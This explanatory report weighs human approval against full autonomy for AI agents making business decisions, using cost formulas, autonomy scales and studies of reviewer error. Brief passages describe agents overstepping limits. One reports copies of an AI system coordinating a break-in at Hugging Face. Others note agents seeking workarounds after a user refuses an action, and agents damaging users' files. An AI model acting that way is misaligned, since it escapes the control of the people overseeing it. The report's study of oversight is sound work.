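# Human approval or full autonomy for AI agents in business decisions, and how trust in agents can be built over time

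## What do "human in the loop" and "full autonomy" mean for an AI agent at work?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by sending messages, moving money or changing files. Businesses now use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, pay invoices and change software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A chatbot's wrong answer usually causes harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent may send a payment before anyone has reviewed it. A firm that uses an agent therefore has to choose, for each kind of decision, whether a person approves it first, watches the agent work, or leaves the decision to the agent.

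There is no universally accepted definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. To count agents in real traffic, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a simpler test of whether an AI system has tools that let it take actions. That test suits a business well enough, because an agent's tools are what allow it to lose the firm money.

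### How an agent acts, and where a person fits in

An agent works towards a goal in a cycle. It plans some steps, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, until the task is done or it needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent, which does not have the cap, asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. It then adjusts its plan to the policy and tries again. The point of using an agent is that it can take steps like these without anyone having written them down beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents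 Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this flexibility is also why no one can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures before it starts.

A person can enter this cycle before the agent acts, by approving either each tool call or the whole plan at the outset. Anthropic added plan approval to its coding agent because users stop paying attention when they get repeated prompts. But a plan describes only what the agent will try. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on how programmers set up such cycles, cites evidence that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that the human checkpoint should be at the irreversible step.

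A person can also watch the agent as it acts and interrupt it, or review the records afterwards, perhaps only for a random share of cases. If a payment has already gone to the wrong account, a later review helps only if the firm can get the money back, but it can prevent similar mistakes. There may also be no person involved at any stage.

Three terms cover most of these arrangements. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes an action and waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the agent decides and acts without approval, and people at most read the records or switch it off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions.

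In everyday use, both terms are much looser, especially "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the action; and machine learning, where human feedback helps to train the system. The definition above matches the weapons usage. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found that technology companies used the phrase for roles ranging from merely prompting an assistant to checking the finished work. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition, "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and call it practically meaningless. They suspect that vendors prefer a vague definition because the phrase then makes a system sound safe without committing anyone to anything.

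Wilson and colleagues ask whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction, which clarifies much of the distinction. If payments stop when the supervisor goes to lunch, there was a human in the loop; if they continue, the human was on the loop at best. This test shows a firm what happens when the supervisor does nothing, but not how carefully the supervisor reads what is on the screen.

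### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a finer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its makers designed it to operate without its user, and they name each of five levels after the role left for the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they run one agent at all five, with the same model, tools and computer. A finance department could do the same with an agent that handles supplier invoices.

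At level 1, the user is the operator. A clerk processes the invoices and asks the agent for help, such as finding a purchase order or suggesting an account code. The clerk plans the work, and the agent changes nothing unless the clerk requests or approves the change.

At Level 2, the user is a collaborator. The clerk and the agent plan the work together and divide the invoices between them. The clerk can edit the agent's entries or take over an invoice halfway through, so both need a shared view of progress.

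At level 3, the user acts as a consultant. The agent plans and carries out most of the payment run, but asks the finance manager for information only the manager has, such as which supplier can wait when cash is short. The manager can request changes but may have no way to take over the work directly.

At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent pays invoices alone and turns to the manager only when it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches an action that needs sign-off. The manager can decide beforehand which actions need sign-off, such as any payment to a new bank account.

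At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent makes every payment and works around obstacles on its own. The manager can read the activity log and shut the agent down with an emergency switch, but has no other control.

Level 5 is full autonomy as defined above, and level 1 has a human in the loop in the strict sense. A level 4 agent has a human in the loop for payments to new accounts and possibly nobody for the rest, so calling an agent "level 4" means little without specifying which actions require approval. No level is specific to a human on the loop, which Liu and colleagues put in the same middle risk band as levels 3 and 4. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an "approver" need not be a person.

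Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can run alone on a narrow, simple job. This seems right, and it means a business can adopt a better model without reducing supervision. But they concede that capability influences autonomy, and they propose measuring autonomy by the least human help an agent needs to pass a set of tasks, which comes close to measuring capability. A fair reading is that a firm sets an agent's autonomy by design, but the agent's capability limits how much autonomy is sensible.

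Usage data from programmers are consistent with this. Anthropic found that the longest stretches its coding agent worked without stopping nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across new model releases, but it should have jumped with each release if better capability were the only cause. Anthropic concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. However, the evidence comes from one product, and Anthropic sells agents. Running time is also a rough measure, since a better model may finish sooner.

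In practice, the designer is often the firm that buys the agent. Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents. They found that products for building business agents behave like level 1 or 2 while an employee sets up the agent. Once released, the agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and a new email or a database change starts it with no person involved. HubSpot's Breeze, one such product, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A single product can span several levels, so a level describes an agent in a particular job.

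The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how freely it chooses among them. A firm can restrict either one. For example, an agent that can read the accounts but cannot make payments is fairly safe to leave unsupervised.

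Scales of this kind are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out that a designer can separately automate the gathering of information, its analysis, the choice of an action and the action itself. Rating each stage separately shows which parts people still control, which a single level for the whole system would hide. For example, X0PA, a recruitment software company that IMDA describes, uses agents to match and rank candidates but leaves shortlisting and the final selection to recruiters and hiring managers.

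### What makes a decision consequential

Feng and colleagues admit that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may have trouble identifying them, and people have trouble with this too. A decision is consequential if an error in it would cost money, harm someone or be hard to undo. How consequential it is depends on the size of the loss, whether anyone can reverse it, who bears it and how soon the error shows.

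Reversibility gets the most attention in guidance for firms. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them, with one that emails outsiders. It counts payments as irreversible and warns that a contract or sale creates further obligations that are hard to undo. Programmers also appear to consider reversibility. In the public collection of agent set-ups that *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines, 36 percent include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect a live system.

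Irreversible actions may be rare overall. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions by agents on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an AI model classified the actions, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where undoing things is routine. The share would surely be much higher for an agent in a payments department.

Who bears the loss is easier to overlook. A firm can weigh its own losses against the wages it saves, but it may never hear of a loss that falls on a customer or a job applicant. Timing matters because agents are fast. An error caught at once needs only one correction, but it repeats or spreads if it stays hidden. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that starts from a made-up stock figure and orders far too much or too little.

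Firms and researchers combine these factors in different ways. Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. Another 30 percent, such as corrections to the links between systems, wait for an engineer's approval, and the last 10 percent, which include security changes, form the most serious tier. Liu and colleagues instead score the whole agent on twelve dimensions and put it in the top risk tier if any one score is high, so that low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious danger. But full authority to execute transactions is enough for a high score, so an agent that issues only small refunds would seem to land in the same tier as one that can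 empty the company's account. Scoring each kind of decision, as Dayos did, avoids this problem.

In an invented example, a retailer's agent decides 1,000 refund claims a week, most of them small and about ten of them large. The agent reads each customer's message, checks the order and delivery record against the returns policy, and then pays the claim, refuses it or escalates it to a person. If it wrongly pays a claim, the retailer loses money that is hard to recover, and may not notice until somebody counts the stock. If it wrongly refuses one, the customer bears the loss. Some customers will complain within days, and others will say nothing and shop elsewhere.

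The ten large claims are each consequential because of their size. A single small claim matters little, but there are about 990 of them, and one misreading of the returns policy could affect many before anyone notices. With a human in the loop for everything, the retailer's staff would approve 1,000 decisions a week. With an authority limit, a fixed bound on what the agent may do by itself, they could approve the ten large claims and leave the other 990 to the agent.

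## When is human review worth its cost?

If a retailer has a person approve every refund, it pays for each review, whether or not the agent was wrong. Review is worthwhile only if it prevents losses larger than its cost. The retailer also has to count the mistakes reviewers make.

Let p be the agent's error rate. Let c be the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer catches, and f the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. L is the loss from one wrong decision, and k is the cost of one review, including any delay. Of all the agent's decisions, the reviewer corrects a share p × c and spoils a share (1 − p) × f, so review pays when

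L × [p × c − (1 − p) × f] > k

This assumes that a wrong decision costs the same whether the agent or the reviewer made it. If the losses differ, each term needs its own L. The formula also treats c and f as constant no matter how many cases the reviewer sees, and it compares only average costs.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads figures off invoices and bank statements. It combines the errors reviewers miss and the errors they add into a single error rate after review. The paper also concludes that no single cut-off for review suits every kind of decision, because the losses, review costs and reviewers' skill differ.

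### The refund example

Suppose the retailer's agent gets 2 percent of claims wrong. The reviewer catches 60 percent of these errors and wrongly overturns 0.5 percent of the correct decisions. Each review costs $4, mostly for five minutes of a clerk's time. These figures are invented, but a firm can measure its own catch rate, c, by adding known errors to the approval queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

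On a $120 claim, the agent's 2 percent error rate costs the retailer an expected $2.40 without review. With review, 1.29 percent of decisions are still wrong, made up of 0.8 percent that the reviewer missed and 0.49 percent that the reviewer changed from right to wrong. These errors cost about $1.55 per claim and the review costs $4, for a total of about $5.55, more than double the cost without review. Review is worth its cost only when a wrong decision costs more than about $563.

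If all 990 small claims in a week are for $120, the agent gets about 20 of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 12 of those but changes 5 correct decisions to wrong ones, so 13 wrong decisions remain. At $4 per claim, review costs the retailer $3,960 and saves about $840. For a large claim of $2,000, the same $4 review saves about $14 on average.

The threshold depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 25 percent, the threshold rises from $563 to $40,000, because the reviewer corrects 0.5 percent of all decisions but introduces errors into 0.49 percent. Below a catch rate of 24.5 percent, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, so review isn't justified for a claim of any size.

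A better agent has a similar effect. If its error rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent and the reviewer is as good as before, the threshold rises from $563 to about $3,800. Below an error rate of about 0.8 percent, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. In practice, a reviewer who comes to trust the agent may overturn fewer of its decisions, right or wrong, so f might fall along with c. Still, the old review step may no longer be useful after a firm upgrades its agent.

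For claims of the same size and risk, the formula's answer is to review either all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result with a similar cost model. When the model also includes errors that spread, as when one wrong record leads an agent into further wrong actions, partial review can be cheapest. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, where the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy leaves 78 percent of actions unreviewed. However, the model assumes perfect review, which makes review look better than it is.

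### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is the rare catastrophe. If the agent makes a $1 million mistake on one claim in 100,000, for example by exposing customers' bank details, that adds $10 to the expected loss on every claim. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of such mistakes saves $6 per claim, so review is now worth its cost even on the smallest refunds. At 1,000 claims a week, though, the retailer would expect only one such mistake about every two years, and until one happened, review would look like a waste of money in its records. The average is also a poor guide if a single loss could bankrupt the firm. A spending cap or tighter permissions may limit such a loss more cheaply than a reviewer can.

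L should also include harm to people outside the firm, such as customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses, but the retailer has little reason to count a refusal that saves it money. If half of all wrong decisions are refusals and the retailer counts these as free, it will put the average loss from a wrong decision on a $120 claim at $60, and claims will have to be twice as large before it thinks review worthwhile. Wrong payments and bad loans do eventually show up in the accounts, but later than the saving on reviews. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, warned in Mills's *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (2026) that a firm can raise its automation rate while the system approves bad loans or pays claims it shouldn't.

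An error rate of 2 percent may mean 20 unrelated mistakes each week, or 49 weeks without mistakes and then one in which the agent gets all 1,000 claims wrong after a change to the returns policy. The average is the same, but at $120 a claim the retailer loses $120,000 in the bad week. The formula undervalues review when errors cluster like this, because a clerk who notices the pattern on the third claim can stop the agent before it decides the rest. The first few reviews are therefore worth far more than one corrected claim each, which favours checking a few claims every day over checking none. Many copies of one agent can also do damage together. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) recounts how copies of one OpenAI system coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

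Finally, the rule itself can change p. If customers learn that nobody looks at claims below $563, dishonest ones will claim $500. Reviewing a claim of that size is worth its cost once the error rate passes about 2.2 percent. The rate in the example is already 2 percent, so a little fraud would make the threshold wrong. The retailer can keep the exact figure secret or review some of the smaller claims at random.

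### When reviewers become the bottleneck

The cost k includes delay, and delay depends on how many other cases are waiting. Reviewing 1,000 claims a week at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. Two full-time clerks work 80 hours a week, so the backlog grows by 40 claims every week. As it grows, customers wait longer and k rises well above $4. The clerks will probably try to keep up by reading faster, which lowers c.

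At software companies, agents now write code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

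The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Pull requests that did get a human comment took longer. The slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review before the surge, and more than about 114 hours at its peak. Delays across the company later eased, mainly because more changes skipped human review. AI reviewers now looked at 84 percent of pull requests, up from 19 percent.

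It isn't clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. In the formula, c may have been so low for the missing human reviews that the company was right to drop them, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same errors. But reversals are a crude measure and miss defects that take months to show. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

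Other data show the same strain. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the analytics company Faros AI found in 2025 that teams with high AI adoption merged 98 percent more pull requests, while review time rose 91 percent. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational. In that survey, 56 percent said AI-written code had made it harder to keep up with reviews, and 22 percent said it had made it easier. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47 percent said more often than before and 19 percent said less often. One developer said that colleagues in a rush want approval without a review.

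Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. The most overloaded people have the most reason to use AI, so this comparison could hide a benefit. Most respondents said it had made their own reviews faster and better.

Because a clerk's attention is limited, reviewing a $120 claim costs more than $4 if it delays the review of a $2,000 claim or leaves the clerk too tired to read the larger claim properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a coding agent whose reviewer tires as requests pile up. In the model, safety is greatest when the agent escalates only some of its actions, and escalating more makes the outcome worse. The reviewers were simulated, so a firm cannot copy the best rate found, but the mechanism is plausible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per reviewer, above which the firm has to slow the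 agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slower refunds would at least be easier for the retailer to notice than the harm done by clerks who skim claims.

### Long tasks and where to put a check

So far each claim has been a single decision, but many agents carry out long tasks in which each step depends on the ones before. If a task has n steps, each right with probability q, and nobody corrects a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability q to the power n. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a task with 20 steps at 95 percent each, which succeeds only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would succeed 82 percent of the time.

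The same arithmetic makes small improvements in per-step accuracy valuable, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, its chance of completing the whole task drops below half at 14 steps. At 99 percent this happens at 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent at 693.

Real agents follow this rule only loosely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76 percent of short tasks and 22 percent of long ones, while the rule predicts 33 percent for tasks about four times as long. But the average across all ten models fell from 76 to about 51 percent, a much smaller drop than the rule predicts.

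Actual results can differ from the formula in either direction. Agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, which improves results. Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound because errors are correlated, but correlation alone would make the formula an underestimate, because more runs finish without mistakes when the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) treats this kind of estimate as conservative when correct actions tend to occur together.

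Long tasks go worse than the formula predicts because accuracy falls as the task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 44 percent in the last, though part of this fall probably comes from runs that had already gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as only a useful starting assumption and says that runs tend to end either well or very badly. A firm should therefore measure how often whole tasks succeed instead of multiplying the success rates of single steps.

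The formula is still good enough to compare places for a human check. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to process a supplier's invoice, gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and pays the supplier at the end. A reviewer checks the work just before the payment, catches 60 percent of the runs that have gone wrong, and has them corrected. This raises the success rate from 36 to 74 percent. If the same reviewer checks only after step 10, the success rate rises to just 50 percent, because nobody checks the second half. A single check therefore belongs just before the payment, provided the agent has done nothing irreversible by then. If the agent also emails the supplier at step 6, that email needs its own check.

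However, checking only at the end is a poor way to save work. Even if the reviewer catches every error, the agent redoes about 8 of the 20 steps on average, not counting further rework from new mistakes. With a second check halfway, it redoes about 5.

Many errors also seem to enter early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its origin. The median origin was 18 percent of the way through the run, and the failure usually became visible much later. They illustrate this with another run, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person who checked the run after the first few steps could have stopped it.

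*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of checks with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping cart, and corrected the mistakes planted in its work. In half the trials, they checked only the final result. In the others, they also checked at points chosen by a formula that weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find and redo a mistake. The extra checks cut the total time by about 14 percent on average. They cut it by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late.

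Those savings would be smaller with a more reliable agent, because fewer extra checks would be worth making. The simulated agent completed each step correctly 87.5 to 93 percent of the time, which gave it about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task correctly. The experiment also measured only time, but a wrong flight booking costs money too, and the check before the purchase matters most for preventing that loss, however long the check takes.

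*Sherlock* (2025) studied automatic checks in agents' workflows and arrived at a similar order of priority. When the budget is limited, it gives priority to checking the final step, then the opening steps, then the steps that combine many earlier results. For the invoice agent, this suggests one check before payment and, if the task is long enough, another after the agent has identified the supplier and purchase order.

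### Comparing the agent with people

The formula compares the agent alone with the agent plus a reviewer. The retailer has a third option, which is to let a clerk decide the claim from scratch. Suppose this costs $8 per claim, twice as much as a review, and the clerk gets 1 percent of claims wrong. Ignoring what the agent costs to run, the expected cost per claim is then:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer | Clerk alone |
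|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $2.40 | $5.55 | $9.20 |
| $800 | $16.00 | $14.32 | $16.00 |
| $5,000 | $100.00 | $68.50 | $58.00 |

On small claims, the agent alone is cheapest, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the clerk. Having a person review the agent's decisions is cheapest for losses between about $563 and $1,380. Above that, the clerk alone is cheapest, because the agent and reviewer together still get 1.29 percent of claims wrong. This depends on the clerk making fewer mistakes than the agent. If both err 2 percent of the time, the clerk alone is never the cheapest option.

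People's real error rates are often well above zero. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports on UMA, a service where people state how real events turned out so that prediction markets can pay the winners. Their answers were 98.2 percent accurate, so they erred about as often as the invented refund agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, was 89.3 percent accurate on similar questions. People also did better in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), where agents' success rates on a range of office tasks were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than human workers'. Such results go out of date quickly, so a firm needs to repeat the comparison with the agent it means to use.

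The best test of an agent is to give similar cases to it and to people. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an agent that handled standard requests, and they took over when it had trouble. The rest answered everything themselves. Across all the chats, which people mostly handled, 43 percent of customers came back within a week about the same problem, so the staff would fail if the standard were perfection, as would almost any agent.

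The supervised agent shortened the chats and made little difference to how many customers came back, but customers rated the chats it handled much lower. Whether it did better than the workers therefore depends on how much the firm cares about ratings. The experiment also tested the agent only on easy chats, since fewer than one chat in ten was standard enough for it to handle. Supervising the agent on those chats left workers with more attention for difficult customers, and they switched away from those customers less often, a benefit that the review formula would not include.

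## Do human approvers catch an agent's mistakes?

In the refund example, the reviewer catches 60 percent of the agent's errors. That figure is made up, and the value of review depends heavily on it. In experiments, people often catch a smaller share, and giving a person the final say can make a good AI system's results worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, it divided the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores (the standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.8 a large one. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

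In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an approver does. The result depended on whether people or the AI did the task better. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for people alone and 69 percent for people with the AI's advice. On identifying birds, the AI was also 73 percent accurate, but people reached 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

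Most of those systems were older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for only generative AI, using 420 papers that were almost all new to it, and found the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the human checks on their work were small. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure is less certain than the 0.53 figure.

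An approval step is therefore most useful while staff are better than the agent at the decision. But a firm might accept a few more small mistakes if its reviewers stop the very large ones, and average accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole studied a similar problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information, so a manager who can veto every proposal but knows nothing about them has only formal authority.

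In their model, a manager investigates the options and finds the best one with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. A manager who learns nothing accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough that this is better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − E) × e. If the retailer's manager signs all 1,000 refund approvals but looks into only 10 percent of the claims, and the agent has a proposal for every claim, the agent holds real authority over the other 90 percent.

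Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that affect a subordinate's real authority, and both are common in a busy approval queue. They also see a benefit in giving up some control, because subordinates show more initiative when their proposals are likely to be accepted. That benefit may not apply to software.

Approving without looking is rational in the model, and often in an office too. If the agent is right 98 percent of the time, a clerk who approves everything will rarely be wrong. But the firm then pays for and relies on a review that doesn't happen, and the agent makes the decision.

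### Why approvers accept wrong proposals

Even approvers who do look may trust the machine too much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts as well as beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

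Physicians trained in AI still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when some of the AI's advice was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on language models. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the group with error-free advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice.

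An approver of an agent's work has a harder job than these doctors, because the agent delivers a finished product. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic tests. Participants had been warned that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

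In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the required tests, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Participants found evidence like this in 35 cases, and in five of those they did not understand what it meant. A firm that logged only whether reviewers had run extra checks would record 92 percent of these cases as diligently reviewed.

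*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar lapses with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used it for everyday tasks, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. One participant ordering food believed the agent had added three items to the cart because its log recorded three, but it had added two. In a second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

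Reviewers also have trouble noticing what a proposal leaves out. By the time it reaches them, the agent has usually discarded most of the alternatives. A recruiter who approves a shortlist may never see the rejected applicants, and a clerk who approves refund payments never sees the claims that the agent refused. One participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise an agent while it works, because reviewing outputs alone will not reliably catch its errors.

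AI recommendations can sway people even when they see every option. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people picked candidates for 16 kinds of job, in 1,526 hiring scenarios in total. In each, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference.

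The candidates were equally qualified, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), so no single recommendation was an obvious mistake. A reviewer who considers one vacancy at a time can hardly notice the bias. To detect it, the firm would have to count who gets selected over many vacancies.

Professionals did no better in a larger experiment, reported in the European Commission's *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, with advice from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. They were equally likely to follow either kind of advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who ran the experiment, conclude that human oversight did not prevent the system's discrimination. In interviews, participants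 put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many were unsure when to override the AI.

### Fatigue, time and fading skill

People who approve an agent's actions may face hundreds of prompts in one session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had told the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show. Incident reports leave out cases where a user read the prompt and stopped the agent, so they are weak evidence of how often approval works.

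Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accept 93 percent of permission prompts, which could mean either that the proposals are good or that users aren't paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Refusing is also frustrating, because agents tend to look for another way to do what the user just refused. At the software company with the overloaded reviewers, He and colleagues found that a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment.

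Overloaded reviewers make mistakes even when no AI is involved. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles. Most defendants in these cases never respond, so only the court's staff can stop a faulty claim from becoming a judgment. Staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages. The researchers' assistants took 14 minutes per case. In 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, 4 percent had defects that should have prevented it, and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum. People who have four minutes to review each of an agent's proposals will probably make similar mistakes.

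The reviewer's skill also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Frequent use of AI agents did not help. This supports Lisanne Bainbridge's worry, in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), that automation leaves people to supervise work they no longer practise. A clerk who has only ever approved an agent's refund decisions may miss a strange claim that someone who has decided claims for years would probably spot. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because none of these experiments lasted long enough for anyone's skill to fade.

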